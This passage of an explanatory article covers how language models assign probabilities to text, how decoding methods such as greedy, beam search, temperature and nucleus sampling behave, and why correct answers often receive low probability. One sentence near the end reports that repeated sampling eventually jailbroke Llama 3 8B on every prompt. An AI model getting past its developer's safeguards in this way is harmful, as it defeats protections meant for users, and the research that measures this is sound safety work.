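# Why language models give good outputs low probability, and what their probabilities say about the world

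## What a language model's probabilities are and how text is drawn from them

A language model is a statistical model that assigns a probability to every possible piece of text. Claude Shannon's 1948 work on information theory contained the idea, and today's chatbots and coding assistants use it. A language model writes by drawing text from its probabilities, one small piece at a time. Researchers also treat these probabilities as evidence of a model's confidence in an answer, or of what it has learned about the world from its training text. Both uses are complicated by the fact that the most probable text is often bad and a good answer may have a probability close to zero.

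### From tokens to whole texts

The small pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words, and they come from a fixed vocabulary. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) puts its size at roughly 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. An exponential is never zero, so every token gets some probability at every step, even if it would make no sense there.

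The probability of a whole text follows from the chain rule of probability. Write $x$ for the prompt and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for an output of $T$ tokens. Then

$$P(y \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x) \times P(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times P(y_T \mid x, y_{<T}).$$

For any position $t$, the symbol $y_{<t}$ stands for all the output tokens before it. This product is the sequence probability. One special token marks the end of a text, so the model puts a probability on stopping as well.

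A text's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the text gets longer. If every token in a 200-token answer has probability 0.9, the answer has a probability of about 7 in ten billion. Researchers therefore usually work with the log-probability, which is the sum of the logarithms of the token probabilities and is about −21 here. Adding a token can never raise the text's probability, so comparisons between texts of different lengths tend to favour the shorter one. A common remedy is to divide the log-probability by the number of tokens, but this gives an average per token, not the probability of the text.

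A hypothetical model answers the question "Will it rain tomorrow?" in exactly two tokens. The second column of numbers gives the probability of the second token given the first.

| Output | First token | Second token | Sequence probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes. | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Probably not | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| No. | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Probably so | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Probably dry | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
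| Yes! | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| No! | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

The first token is thus "Probably" with probability 0.5, "Yes" with 0.3 and "No" with 0.2.

### What training rewards

Developers first train a model on a very large body of existing text. At each position, the model outputs a probability distribution over the next token. The log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The average log loss over the training text is the cross-entropy, and training adjusts the model's parameters step by step to reduce it.

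Log loss is a proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a scoring rule as a function that scores a forecast with a number once the outcome is known. The rule is proper if a forecaster who believes the distribution $Q$ gets the best expected score by reporting $Q$, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. They write scores as rewards to maximise, while machine learning researchers flip the sign and minimise a loss.

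Suppose that a certain context in the training text continues with one token 70% of the time and with another 30% of the time. A model that gives the first token a probability of 0.7 has an expected log loss of 0.61. At 0.9 the expected loss rises to 0.76, and at 0.99 to 1.39, because the loss is so large when the second token appears. Another rule could score a forecast by the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Under that rule, a forecast of 0.7 scores 0.58 on average and a forecast of 1 scores 0.70, so a forecaster can raise its score by overstating its confidence.

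The general reason is an identity. If $Q$ is the true distribution of the next token and $P$ the model's, then

$$-\sum_v Q(v)\log P(v) = H(Q) + D(Q \,\|\, P).$$

The entropy $H(Q)$ measures how unpredictable the text itself is, and no model can reduce it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D(Q \,\|\, P)$ is never negative and equals zero only when $P = Q$.

Other strictly proper rules exist, but most need the whole distribution to compute a score, which is infeasible when the outcomes are all possible texts. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, point out that the logarithmic score is the only proper rule that depends on the probability of the observed outcome alone. They also explain that training on single tokens is enough because, if every next-token distribution is right, the probability of every whole text is also right by the chain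 rule.

All of this describes a model at the lowest point of the loss, which real training does not reach. Aboulalaâ notes that the true distribution generally lies outside the family of distributions that a given network can express, so training moves toward the closest one in that family. The loss determines which one is closest, and it penalizes some errors far more than others. Putting 3% of the probability on tokens that never occur in a context adds only about 0.03 per token to the loss, whereas the penalty for giving near-zero probability to a token that does occur has no upper limit. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) cautions that a complex model can reach a low loss through high accuracy, so a low loss is also weak evidence that the probabilities are right.

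### Turning probabilities into text

A decoding method is a rule for producing text from next-token distributions. Plain sampling draws each token at random with exactly the probability the model gives it. By the chain rule, the chance of producing a given finished text is then its sequence probability, so the invented model would write "Yes." 27% of the time.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. In the example, it picks "Probably" and then "not", a sequence with probability 0.25. The mode, meaning the most probable text, is "Yes." at 0.27. Greedy decoding misses it because "Probably" is the most probable first token, but its probability is split among three continuations at the second step.

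Finding the mode with certainty would require searching every possible text. Dive into Deep Learning's *Beam Search* puts the count at $10^{40}$ for a vocabulary of 10,000 and outputs of ten tokens. Beam search, the usual approximation, keeps the $k$ most probable partial texts, extends each by every possible token, keeps the $k$ most probable results, and repeats. With $k = 2$, it would keep both "Probably" and "Yes" after the first step and so find "Yes." after the second. With $k = 1$, it is the same as greedy decoding.

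Temperature reshapes each next-token distribution before the draw. At temperature $\tau$, token $v$ gets the probability

$$P_\tau(v) = \frac{P(v)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_u P(u)^{1/\tau}}.$$

A temperature of 1 changes nothing, values above 1 flatten the distribution, and values below 1 sharpen it, until near zero only the top token is left. At 0.5, the first-step probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. After both steps, the probability of "Probably not" has risen from 0.25 to 0.43, while that of "Yes.", the mode, has fallen from 0.27 to 0.23. Lowering the temperature favors the greedy output. Squaring the probabilities of whole texts instead would have kept "Yes." the most likely. This gives the power distribution, which *When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) shows generally differs from low-temperature sampling.

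Temperature never brings a token's probability down to zero. Aboulalaâ illustrates why that matters: if implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, a 500-token text is almost certain to contain at least one, and the model then has to continue from it. The 3% is an illustrative figure. Truncation deals with the problem by removing the least probable tokens and rescaling the rest. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number $k$ of tokens, which fits badly when one context has a single sensible continuation and the next has hundreds. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proposed top-p or nucleus sampling instead. It finds the smallest set $S$ of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold $p$, and draws from

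$$P_S(v) = \frac{P(v)}{\sum_{u \in S} P(u)} \quad \text{for } v \in S, \qquad P_S(v) = 0 \quad \text{otherwise.}$$

With $p = 0.75$, the first step of the example drops "No" and raises the probabilities of "Probably" and "Yes" to 0.625 and 0.375. Low temperature and tight truncation are both forms of near-greedy decoding, which stays close to greedy decoding but keeps some randomness.

### Strings, answers and events

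The probabilities in the table belong to strings, that is, to exact sequences of tokens. Someone who asks about rain wants an answer, and several strings can express the same answer. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, use a mapping $\phi$ from each string to what it refers to, so that the probability of an answer $a$ is a sum:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{y \,:\, \phi(y) = a} P(y \mid x).$$

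The probabilities of "Yes.", "Yes!" and "Probably so" add up to 0.45 for rain, and those of the other four strings add up to 0.55 for no rain. The most probable string therefore means rain, although no rain is the more probable answer. These totals depend on a judgement about which strings mean the same thing, since one could reasonably count "Probably not" and "No." as different answers.

Nobody can list all the strings that a real model might produce, but one can sample and count. Self-consistency, which Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced, does this for questions with a definite final answer. It samples several outputs, each with its own written reasoning, discards the reasoning, and returns the most frequent answer:

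$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a).$$

Here $a_i$ is the final answer in the $i$-th of $m$ outputs. With enough plain samples from the invented model, the vote would return "no rain". Wang and colleagues drew 40 outputs per question at temperatures of 0.5 or 0.7, so their vote estimated the most probable answer under a sharpened distribution.

The model's 0.45 describes how a text of this kind is likely to continue. It matches the actual chance of rain only if the training text reports rain faithfully and in proportion, which it often does not. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention the colour of a yellow one. They also distinguish three distributions that a user might want from a model. A model can also write out a probability, such as "30%", but it generates this figure as it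 does any other text, and the figures it writes for rain and for no rain need not add up to 100%.

### Base models, post-trained models and calibration

A base model has only learned to predict the next token of existing text. Developers have trained most models in current use further on instructions, preferences or rewards, which is called post-training. Training on instructions typically keeps the log loss but applies it to selected examples of helpful responses, so the target is no longer the distribution of text at large. Preference training maximises a reward, and Wagner and Abend observe that a model would maximise a simple reward by putting all its probability on the best response. In practice, developers add a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier distribution. The argument from proper scoring rules does not apply to preference training.

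Probabilities are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that claims made with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Calibration does not require much knowledge. A forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day is calibrated, but is of little help to someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

Holtzman and colleagues found in 2019 that plain samples from OpenAI's GPT-2, a base model, were often incoherent and that beam search produced repetitive loops. The text improved when they cut off the tail of each distribution. This is puzzling because log loss is lowest when a model matches the distribution of human text, and plain sampling reproduces the model's distribution exactly. Plain samples from a good base model should therefore read like human writing without any change to the distribution.

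## Maximising, sampling and near-greedy decoding compared

Machine translation gives the clearest early evidence about maximising, because the source sentence determines most of what a good output says and researchers can compare the output with a human translation. The neural translation systems of the 2010s usually used beam search.

### Wider beams and exact search in translation

In older statistical systems, a wider beam usually found translations that were both more probable and better. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, tested whether this was true of neural systems in eight language pairs. Quality rose with beam width at first, but in almost every case it fell beyond some point. The best width ranged from 4 for Czech to English to about 30 for English to Romanian. Wide beams did worse mainly because they produced shorter translations. Dividing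 the log-probability by the translation's length moved the best width to between 30 and 50 in most cases, but quality still fell beyond that.

A small beam can give better translations than greedy decoding. Translation researchers usually measure quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human reference translation. In *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures* (2017), greedy decoding scored 20.66 and a beam of three scored 21.55, but very large beams did worse. *Leveraging Sentence Similarity in Natural Language Generation* (2019) cites work by Cohen and Beck that found the same decline in image captioning and summarisation.

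Beam search only approximates the mode, so these results left open whether the mode itself was bad. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, answered this with a search that is guaranteed to find it:

1. Run ordinary beam search and record the log-probability of the best complete translation. Call it $\gamma$. The mode must be at least this probable.
2. Build translations token by token, following each branch to its end before trying the next one. At every point, try the end marker first.
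3. Abandon a partial translation as soon as its log-probability falls below $\gamma$. Further tokens can only lower it, so no completion of this text can be the mode.
4. Whenever a complete translation beats $\gamma$, record it and raise $\gamma$ to its log-probability. Later branches then end sooner.

When no branches are left, the last translation recorded is the mode. In the invented rain model, greedy decoding finds "Probably not" at 0.25. The exact search would drop every text that begins with "No", because that token's probability of 0.2 is already below 0.25, and would then find "Yes." at 0.27.

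Stahlberg and Byrne ran the search on 2,169 English sentences with a system that translates into German.

| Search | BLEU | Sentences where it missed the mode | Empty outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

The most probable translation was empty, containing only the end marker, for 51.8% of the sentences. This was true of almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens. A beam of 100 still failed to find the most probable translation for 53.6% of sentences, and these failures kept the translations usable. With a larger and more carefully tuned system, the most probable translation was empty for 25.8% of sentences, so a better model reduced the problem but did not remove it. The empty output has the same advantage in probability that any short text has over a long one.

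Banning the empty output did not help much. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be longer than a quarter of the source sentence, many of the most probable remaining translations were only 0.3 to 0.5 times as long as the source. They then fixed the length exactly, testing this on 48.3% of the sentences. Exact search scored 37.0 when restricted to the length of the beam search output, the same as beam search with a beam of 10, and 37.9 when restricted to the length of the human translation. So the most probable translation of a sensible length was about as good as anything beam search found, and nearly all the loss in quality from maximising came from comparing short texts with long ones.

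### Loops and incoherence in open-ended text

Open-ended prompts raise other problems besides length. In 2019, Holtzman and colleagues used GPT-2 Large (762 million parameters) to continue the opening paragraphs of web pages. They generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each decoding method and computed the passages' perplexity under the same model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss per token, so a perplexity of 10 corresponds to a typical token probability of one in ten. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

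| Text | Perplexity | Repetitive passages | HUSE score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 12.38 | 0.28% | – |
| Greedy | 1.50 | 73.66% | – |
| Beam of 16 | 1.48 | 28.94% | – |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% | 0.67 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% | 0.79 |
| Top-k, $k = 40$ | 6.88 | 0.78% | 0.19 |
| Top-k, $k = 640$ | 13.82 | 0.28% | 0.94 |
| Top-p, $p = 0.95$ | 13.13 | 0.36% | 0.97 |

At these average rates, a 200-token beam output is about $10^{184}$ times as probable as a human passage of the same length, so the bad text cannot be the result of beam search failing to find probable passages. Many of the beam outputs were loops. In a story about unicorns, beam search with a width of 32 repeated the name of a Mexican university until the passage ended. Holtzman and colleagues also found that, for the vast majority of phrases they tried, each repetition made the next one more probable.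 With widths of 64 or more, GPT-2 tended to stop immediately after the prompt, a result much like the empty translations.

Plain sampling had the opposite problem. The samples wandered off the subject and contained invented words such as "umidauda". If GPT-2's distribution matched that of human web text, plain samples and human passages would have the same perplexity on average, but the samples' perplexity was almost twice as high. Plain sampling therefore did badly partly because training had not brought GPT-2 close enough to the human distribution. Holtzman and colleagues blamed the tail of each next-token distribution, where tens of thousands of unlikely tokens together have too much probability.

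For each method tested, 20 people rated how typical each of 200 passages was. HUSE measures how hard it is to tell generated text from human text using both these ratings and the model's probability for the passage. Top-p sampling had the highest score, which is the best. Greedy decoding and beam search have no HUSE scores, so the case against them rests on the repetition counts and the examples. HUSE also penalises a lack of variety, so a low score like that of top-k with $k = 40$ need not mean that readers disliked the text. The truncated methods first scored close to zero although people favoured them, so Holtzman and colleagues mixed some of the untruncated distribution back in before computing the scores in the table.

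### Short answers, mathematics and code

GPT-2 was a small base model. Song, Wang and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with post-trained models in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*. They tested greedy decoding against plain sampling, averaging the sampled scores over 16 to 128 runs. Each cell below gives the greedy score followed by the sampled average.

| Benchmark | GPT-4-Turbo | Llama-3-8B | Yi-1.5-34B |
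| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Redux (multiple choice) | 82.6 / 82.4 | 47.8 / 50.7 | 83.2 / 82.2 |
| MixEval (short answers) | 89.2 / 88.8 | 74.6 / 72.5 | 81.9 / 81.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.5 / 83.8 | 67.6 / 64.4 | 85.4 / 81.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 89.6 / 84.1 | 58.5 / 31.8 | 64.6 / 49.3 |
| Arena-Hard (technical requests) | 80.1 / 75.2 | 23.5 / 18.4 | 42.8 / 40.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (general requests) | 49.6 / 50.1 | 26.8 / 29.2 | 34.9 / 35.0 |

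Greedy decoding usually scores higher than sampling, but only slightly when answers are short, and Llama-3-8B did better with sampling on the multiple-choice questions. Song and colleagues attribute the small gaps to the narrow range of possible answers. The gap is much wider for code, probably because one badly chosen token can break a program.

Greedy decoding can reach a correct final answer through wrong reasoning. In one of their examples, ten karate classes cost $60 in total, and the problem is to find how many a boy can miss before the price per class attended exceeds $10. Qwen2-7B's greedy output gives the right answer, four, while 89% of 128 samples are wrong. But the greedy output calculates a price of $6 per class and then subtracts that 6 from the number of classes.

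Greedy decoding's advantage is less reliable on creative requests. On the creative tasks in WildBench, a collection of requests from real users, Llama-3-8B scored 42.2 with greedy decoding and 42.4 with sampling, and Yi-1.5-6B scored 32.1 with both. Qwen2-7B still did much better with greedy decoding, scoring 39.6 against 31.4. WildBench scores each response separately, so these results don't measure variety, which someone who asks for a story idea several times would presumably want. On AlpacaEval, sampling scored higher for most models, but this is a weak exception to greedy decoding's general advantage because several of the differences are smaller than the spread between individual sampled runs.

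More recent work still finds that greedy decoding is best on some tasks that demand precision. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) measured whether nested expressions survived a round trip through Microsoft's Phi-4, a 2024 model, at temperatures from 0 to 1. Accuracy was 35.7% with greedy decoding, 30.7% at a temperature of 0.4 and 13.9% at 1. It hardly fell for expressions nested two levels deep, but dropped from 34.6% to 12.7% for those nested five levels deep. This would be expected if each extra step gives sampling another chance to go wrong.

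### Long reasoning

Reasoning models are post-trained models that write a long chain of thought, often thousands of tokens, before they answer. Greedy decoding works worst for these models, even though the same logic implies that sampling should harm them most.

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested nine open reasoning models on the 2024 and 2025 problems of the AIME, a mathematics contest for high-school students. They drew 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. They counted a response as looping if the same run of 30 consecutive words or tokens appeared in it at least 20 times. All nine models looped at low temperatures, and looped less as the temperature rose. Among the Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on outputs of its R1 model, the 1.5-billion-parameter version looped in 76% of responses with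 greedy decoding, and the 32-billion version in 37%. Models generally looped more on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of responses to the hardest problems and 13% of responses to the easiest.

OpenThinker3 can also be compared with its teacher, QwQ-32B, the larger model it was trained to imitate. With greedy decoding, the student looped in 30% of its responses and the teacher in only 4%. Pipis and colleagues cut off one of the student's outputs just before the final loop and let the teacher continue greedily. The teacher made substantial progress on the problem without getting stuck. This is only one transcript, but the gap in overall rates also suggests that the student learned its teacher's distribution imperfectly, since a perfect copy would not loop so much more often. Raising the temperature removed most of the loops, but the student's responses were still longer than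 the teacher's, so Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap.

Loops lower accuracy because a model that repeats itself until it reaches the token limit never gives an answer. Jiang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts*, report that 26–32% of greedy outputs on two sets of mathematics problems failed to finish within the token limit, and most of these were repeating a fixed phrase. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that moving from greedy decoding to a temperature of 0.6 raised accuracy from 60.6% to 65.0% for a version of Qwen3-32B compressed to two bits per parameter. Loops fell from 28.8% to 18.0% of outputs, and the average output became about 30% shorter. Such heavy compression damages a model, so the gap may be smaller for the original. A compressed 8-billion-parameter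 version looped in almost every output at both settings, and its accuracy stayed at about 16–17%.

Other papers also report better results with sampling. *A State-Transition Framework for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that sampling at temperature 0.6 improved both models it compared, mainly by reducing repetition. *Light-R1* (2025) reports that models with long chains of thought generally do better with sampling than with greedy decoding.

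Greedy decoding can also fail because the model never gives an answer. *Scrouting* (2026) describes a model that searches a code repository for the files a coding agent will need. On 450 tasks, greedy decoding found the right files at a rate of 0.11, while a single sample at a temperature of 0.9 reached 0.31. Sampling did better because the model reported a result in 72% of runs, compared with 21% under greedy decoding. When it did report a result, the share of correct files found was lower with sampling (0.43 against 0.52), so a comparison of completed answers alone would have favoured greedy decoding.

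Raising the temperature helps only up to a point. In *p-less Sampling* (2025), which tested temperatures from 0.5 to 2, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 lost accuracy at high temperatures under most sampling methods. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that temperatures of about 2 reduced repeated responses but substantially lowered accuracy for most of the models tested. DeepSeek-V3 produced nonsense in one of two runs, while a distilled 32-billion-parameter Qwen model was hardly affected.

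### What developers recommend

Developers give similar advice. DeepSeek recommends a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7 for its R1 models, ideally 0.6, to prevent "endless repetitions or incoherent outputs". Holtzman and colleagues had described both failures in GPT-2. DeepSeek says its own website and app use 0.6 for the May 2025 update of R1.

Qwen's *Quickstart*, the guide to Alibaba's Qwen3 models, recommends a temperature of 0.6, top-p of 0.95 and top-k of 20 when the model reasons before answering, and warns, "DO NOT use greedy decoding". Without the reasoning step, it recommends a slightly higher temperature of 0.7 but tighter truncation, with top-p at 0.8. The advice for later versions may differ. In *Inconsistent parameters recommendation*, a user called PhilippeEiffel quotes the Qwen3.6 page as recommending a temperature of 1.0 for reasoning tasks without thinking mode, and complains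 that the page contradicts itself.

Some of these settings restrict sampling more than others. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) puts the usual recommended temperatures between 0.6 and 1. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) ran OpenAI's open gpt-oss models at a temperature of 1 with no top-p truncation and a top-k of 40, which is close to plain sampling. But post-training may already have concentrated the distribution of such a model, so a temperature of 1 does not mean the same thing as it does for GPT-2. Song and colleagues found that preference training reduced the spread of scores between samples on several benchmarks. Success at a temperature of 1 is therefore not evidence that plain sampling from a base model would work as well.

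### What an explanation has to cover

Cautious decoding works well for translation, short factual answers and code, though for short answers the choice of method makes little difference. Strict greedy decoding fails in long reasoning and open-ended text, and whether it helps on creative requests depends on the model. In most of these cases, mild sharpening works better than either greedy decoding or unsharpened sampling. All of these methods sharpen one token at a time, whereas sampling from the power distribution sharpens over whole sequences and is a separate case.

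An explanation that covers only why the mode is bad doesn't account for the incoherence of GPT-2's plain samples, which were less probable than human text. Unlikely tokens in the tail can't explain the loops in greedy decoding, which never picks from the tail. A full explanation also has to fit the translation results, where probability was a poor guide to quality across lengths but a decent one among translations of the same length.

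Training must also affect how often a model loops. Pipis and colleagues found that the instruction-trained versions of some Qwen and Phi-4 models hardly looped, while reasoning models built from the same families looped a lot. Both kinds of model assign probabilities to text in the same way, so the chain rule and the number of possible texts cannot explain the difference. QwQ-32B also looped far less often than it should have if greedy decoding were bound to fail on long outputs.

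## How little probability correct answers receive

A correct answer can have a low probability because its text is long, because many other wordings mean the same thing, or because the model rarely gives that answer in any wording. Of these, only the last points to a defect in the model, and it does so when the question has a definite answer that the prompt or the model's training should supply.

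### Long texts

The probability of a sequence shrinks with its length. Even if a model gives the tokens of a correct 300-token solution to a mathematics problem an average probability of 0.95, the whole solution has a probability of only about 2 in 10 million. Any particular sequence of 22 coin tosses is about as improbable, also because there are so many alternatives. If 80% of the model's attempts are correct and each correct solution is about this improbable, then roughly 4 million different solutions make up that 80%.

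Wrong solutions of the same length can be just as improbable as correct ones, so a correct solution's low probability alone doesn't show whether the model can solve the problem. Even a model that never made a mistake would give each of its solutions a tiny probability if it varied its wording.

### Many wordings for one answer

When researchers score a multiple-choice test by taking the listed option with the highest probability, the wording of the options can distort the result. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) give the example of a person who wants to submerge himself in water. The only sensible option listed is "whirlpool bath", but a model will put much of its probability on "bathtub", which is not listed. A silly option such as "puddle" can then get a higher probability than the right answer. They call this surface form competition, because strings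 with the same meaning compete for a total probability of one. It does little harm when a model writes freely, since "bathtub" is a good answer.

Their correction divides each option's probability by the probability it would have after a generic prompt from the same kind of test, such as "the answer is:":

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_{\text{generic}})}.$$

As an invented example, suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.001 after the question and 0.00001 after the generic prompt. Dividing the first by the second gives a score of 100. If "puddle" has probabilities of 0.002 and 0.0005, its score is 4. The corrected score measures how much the question raises an option's probability, so a rare phrase no longer ranks low just because it is rare.

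Holtzman and colleagues tried this on 16 test sets with GPT-2 and its 2020 successor, GPT-3. The table gives the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model on five of them.

| Test | Raw probability | Average per token | Corrected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
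| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

The corrected score was best or tied for best on 62.5% of the test sets for this model. It failed badly on HellaSwag, where many wrong continuations are strange in themselves, because dividing by an option's own probability removes the evidence that it is strange.

To check that competition was the cause, they flipped COPA. The original test compares "it was crowded" with "it was 3 AM" as continuations of "The bar closed because". The flipped test measures the probability of one string, "the bar closed", after each of the two causes, so there are no rival strings. Raw probability then did about as well as the corrected score on the original test, and they concluded that competition was the main problem. The results are only weak evidence for this. Raw probability did better on the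 flipped test than on the original for four of the eight models, worse for three and the same for one, and the largest model dropped from 85.2 to 83.6. The flipped sentences are also less natural, which may have hidden a gain. One example is more persuasive. Changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered the log-probability of the correct option from about −16 to −20 in the original test, but left it at about −12 in the flipped one.

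*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a condition under which competition cannot matter. If all the strings outside the list together have less probability than the gap between the top two options, regrouping strings by meaning cannot change which option ranks first. In the invented rain model, a test with the options "Yes." and "No." gives them 0.27 and 0.18, a gap of 0.09. The other strings total 0.55, which is enough for competition to change the result, and here it does, because "Yes." is the more probable string although "no rain" is the more likely answer. Competition can't be the only source of errors, though, since the paper also finds that moving more probability onto the listed options does not always improve accuracy.

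The researcher wanted the probability of an answer but measured the probability of one way to write it, so the low result is not a defect in the model.

### Answers the model seldom reaches

Counting correct attempts instead of strings removes the effects of length and wording. Let $p$ be the probability that one sampled attempt is correct, however the model words it. If the attempts are independent, all $k$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

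$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

A 1% chance per attempt becomes 63% over 100 attempts.

In practice, researchers have to estimate pass@k from a limited number of samples. Suppose that one sample in ten is correct and $k = 5$. Putting 0.1 into the formula gives 41%, and this method gives values that are too low on average. The usual estimator asks instead how many of the possible sets of five samples contain the correct one. Half of them do, so the estimate is 50%. With $N$ samples, of which $C$ are correct, it is

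$$1 - \binom{N-C}{k} \bigg/ \binom{N}{k}.$$

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, averaged this over the problems in a benchmark and called the result coverage, the share of problems that at least one of $k$ samples solves.

| Model and benchmark | One attempt | Many attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, SWE-bench Lite (software repairs) | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |
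| Gemma-2B, CodeContests (programming contests) | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |
| Pythia-160M, MATH (mathematics problems) | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) |

The best system at the time solved 43% of SWE-bench Lite in a single attempt, so a weaker model could outperform it by trying repeatedly. The Pythia result is less impressive than it looks because Brown and colleagues counted a mathematics sample as correct if its final answer was right, and a model with 160 million parameters that generates 10,000 samples will reach many right answers by luck. Programs have to pass tests, which is much harder to do by guessing. On CodeContests, none of the Pythia models solved any problem in 10,000 attempts. Endless sampling would eventually produce a solution, since no program has a probability of zero, but this has no practical value.

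Someone also has to find the correct sample. Unit tests can do this for code, and proof checkers can do it for formal proofs. For ordinary mathematics problems, Brown and colleagues tried majority voting and reward models, models trained to score outputs. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, while the best selection method improved only from 40.50% to 41.41%. When a wrong answer is more common than the right one, drawing more samples only makes a majority vote more certain to miss the right answer.

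A model's average success rate on a benchmark doesn't determine how much repeated attempts help. If the model has a 1% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, it will solve about 63% of them when given 100 attempts at each. If it always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the rest, its average is also 1%, but extra attempts won't solve any more problems.

This spread of difficulty also explains the shape of the coverage curves. Brown and colleagues found that minus the logarithm of coverage often falls roughly as a power law, $a k^{-b}$, with constants $a$ and $b$ for each model and benchmark. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, point out that this is puzzling, because on any one problem the same quantity is close to $(1-p)^k$ for large $k$, which shrinks exponentially, much faster than a power law. They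 confirmed the exponential decline on individual problems in the Pythia data.

The slow decline comes from averaging over problems. In an invented benchmark whose success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of problems still unsolved after $k$ attempts is

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k \, dp = \frac{1}{k+1}.$$

This leaves 10% unsolved after 9 attempts and 1% after 99, whereas a single problem with $p = 0.5$ has a 0.2% chance of remaining unsolved after 9 attempts. The problems still unsolved after $k$ attempts are mostly those with a success rate below about $1/k$, and there are always some left. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that a power law with exponent $b$ appears if the density of success rates near zero is proportional to $p^{\,b-1}$. They also prove the converse under mild conditions.

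Llama 3 8B was an exception in tests of jailbreaking (getting a model to produce output that its developer has tried to block). The success rate rose faster than any power law. Every prompt eventually worked, so there was no tail of nearly impossible cases to slow the increase.

A success rate of 1% on a problem with a definite answer means that the model puts 99% of its probability on outputs that fail. This is a defect in a problem solver, even if repeated sampling makes up for it. But a model that forecasts a 10% chance of rain has not made a mistake just because it rains. Researchers dispute whether training with rewards does more than make rare correct answers common. Sharpening can recover such answers only if the model already gives the texts that contain them higher probability than other texts.

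### Simple tasks with unlikely answers

A model may fail at a problem simply because the problem is hard. In *Embers of Autoregression* (autoregression is another name for next-token prediction), McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) therefore chose tasks that a simple procedure solves, and varied how likely the correct output was as English text.

One task was to decode rot-13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet. For the likely outputs, the researchers took 100 sentences from a news site. For a less likely set, they replaced some of the words with improbable but grammatical ones of the same length, so that "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" For the least likely set, they shuffled the words within each of those altered sentences, leaving the first and last in place. They used GPT-2 to check that the decoded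 sentences differed in probability and that the coded versions did not differ much.

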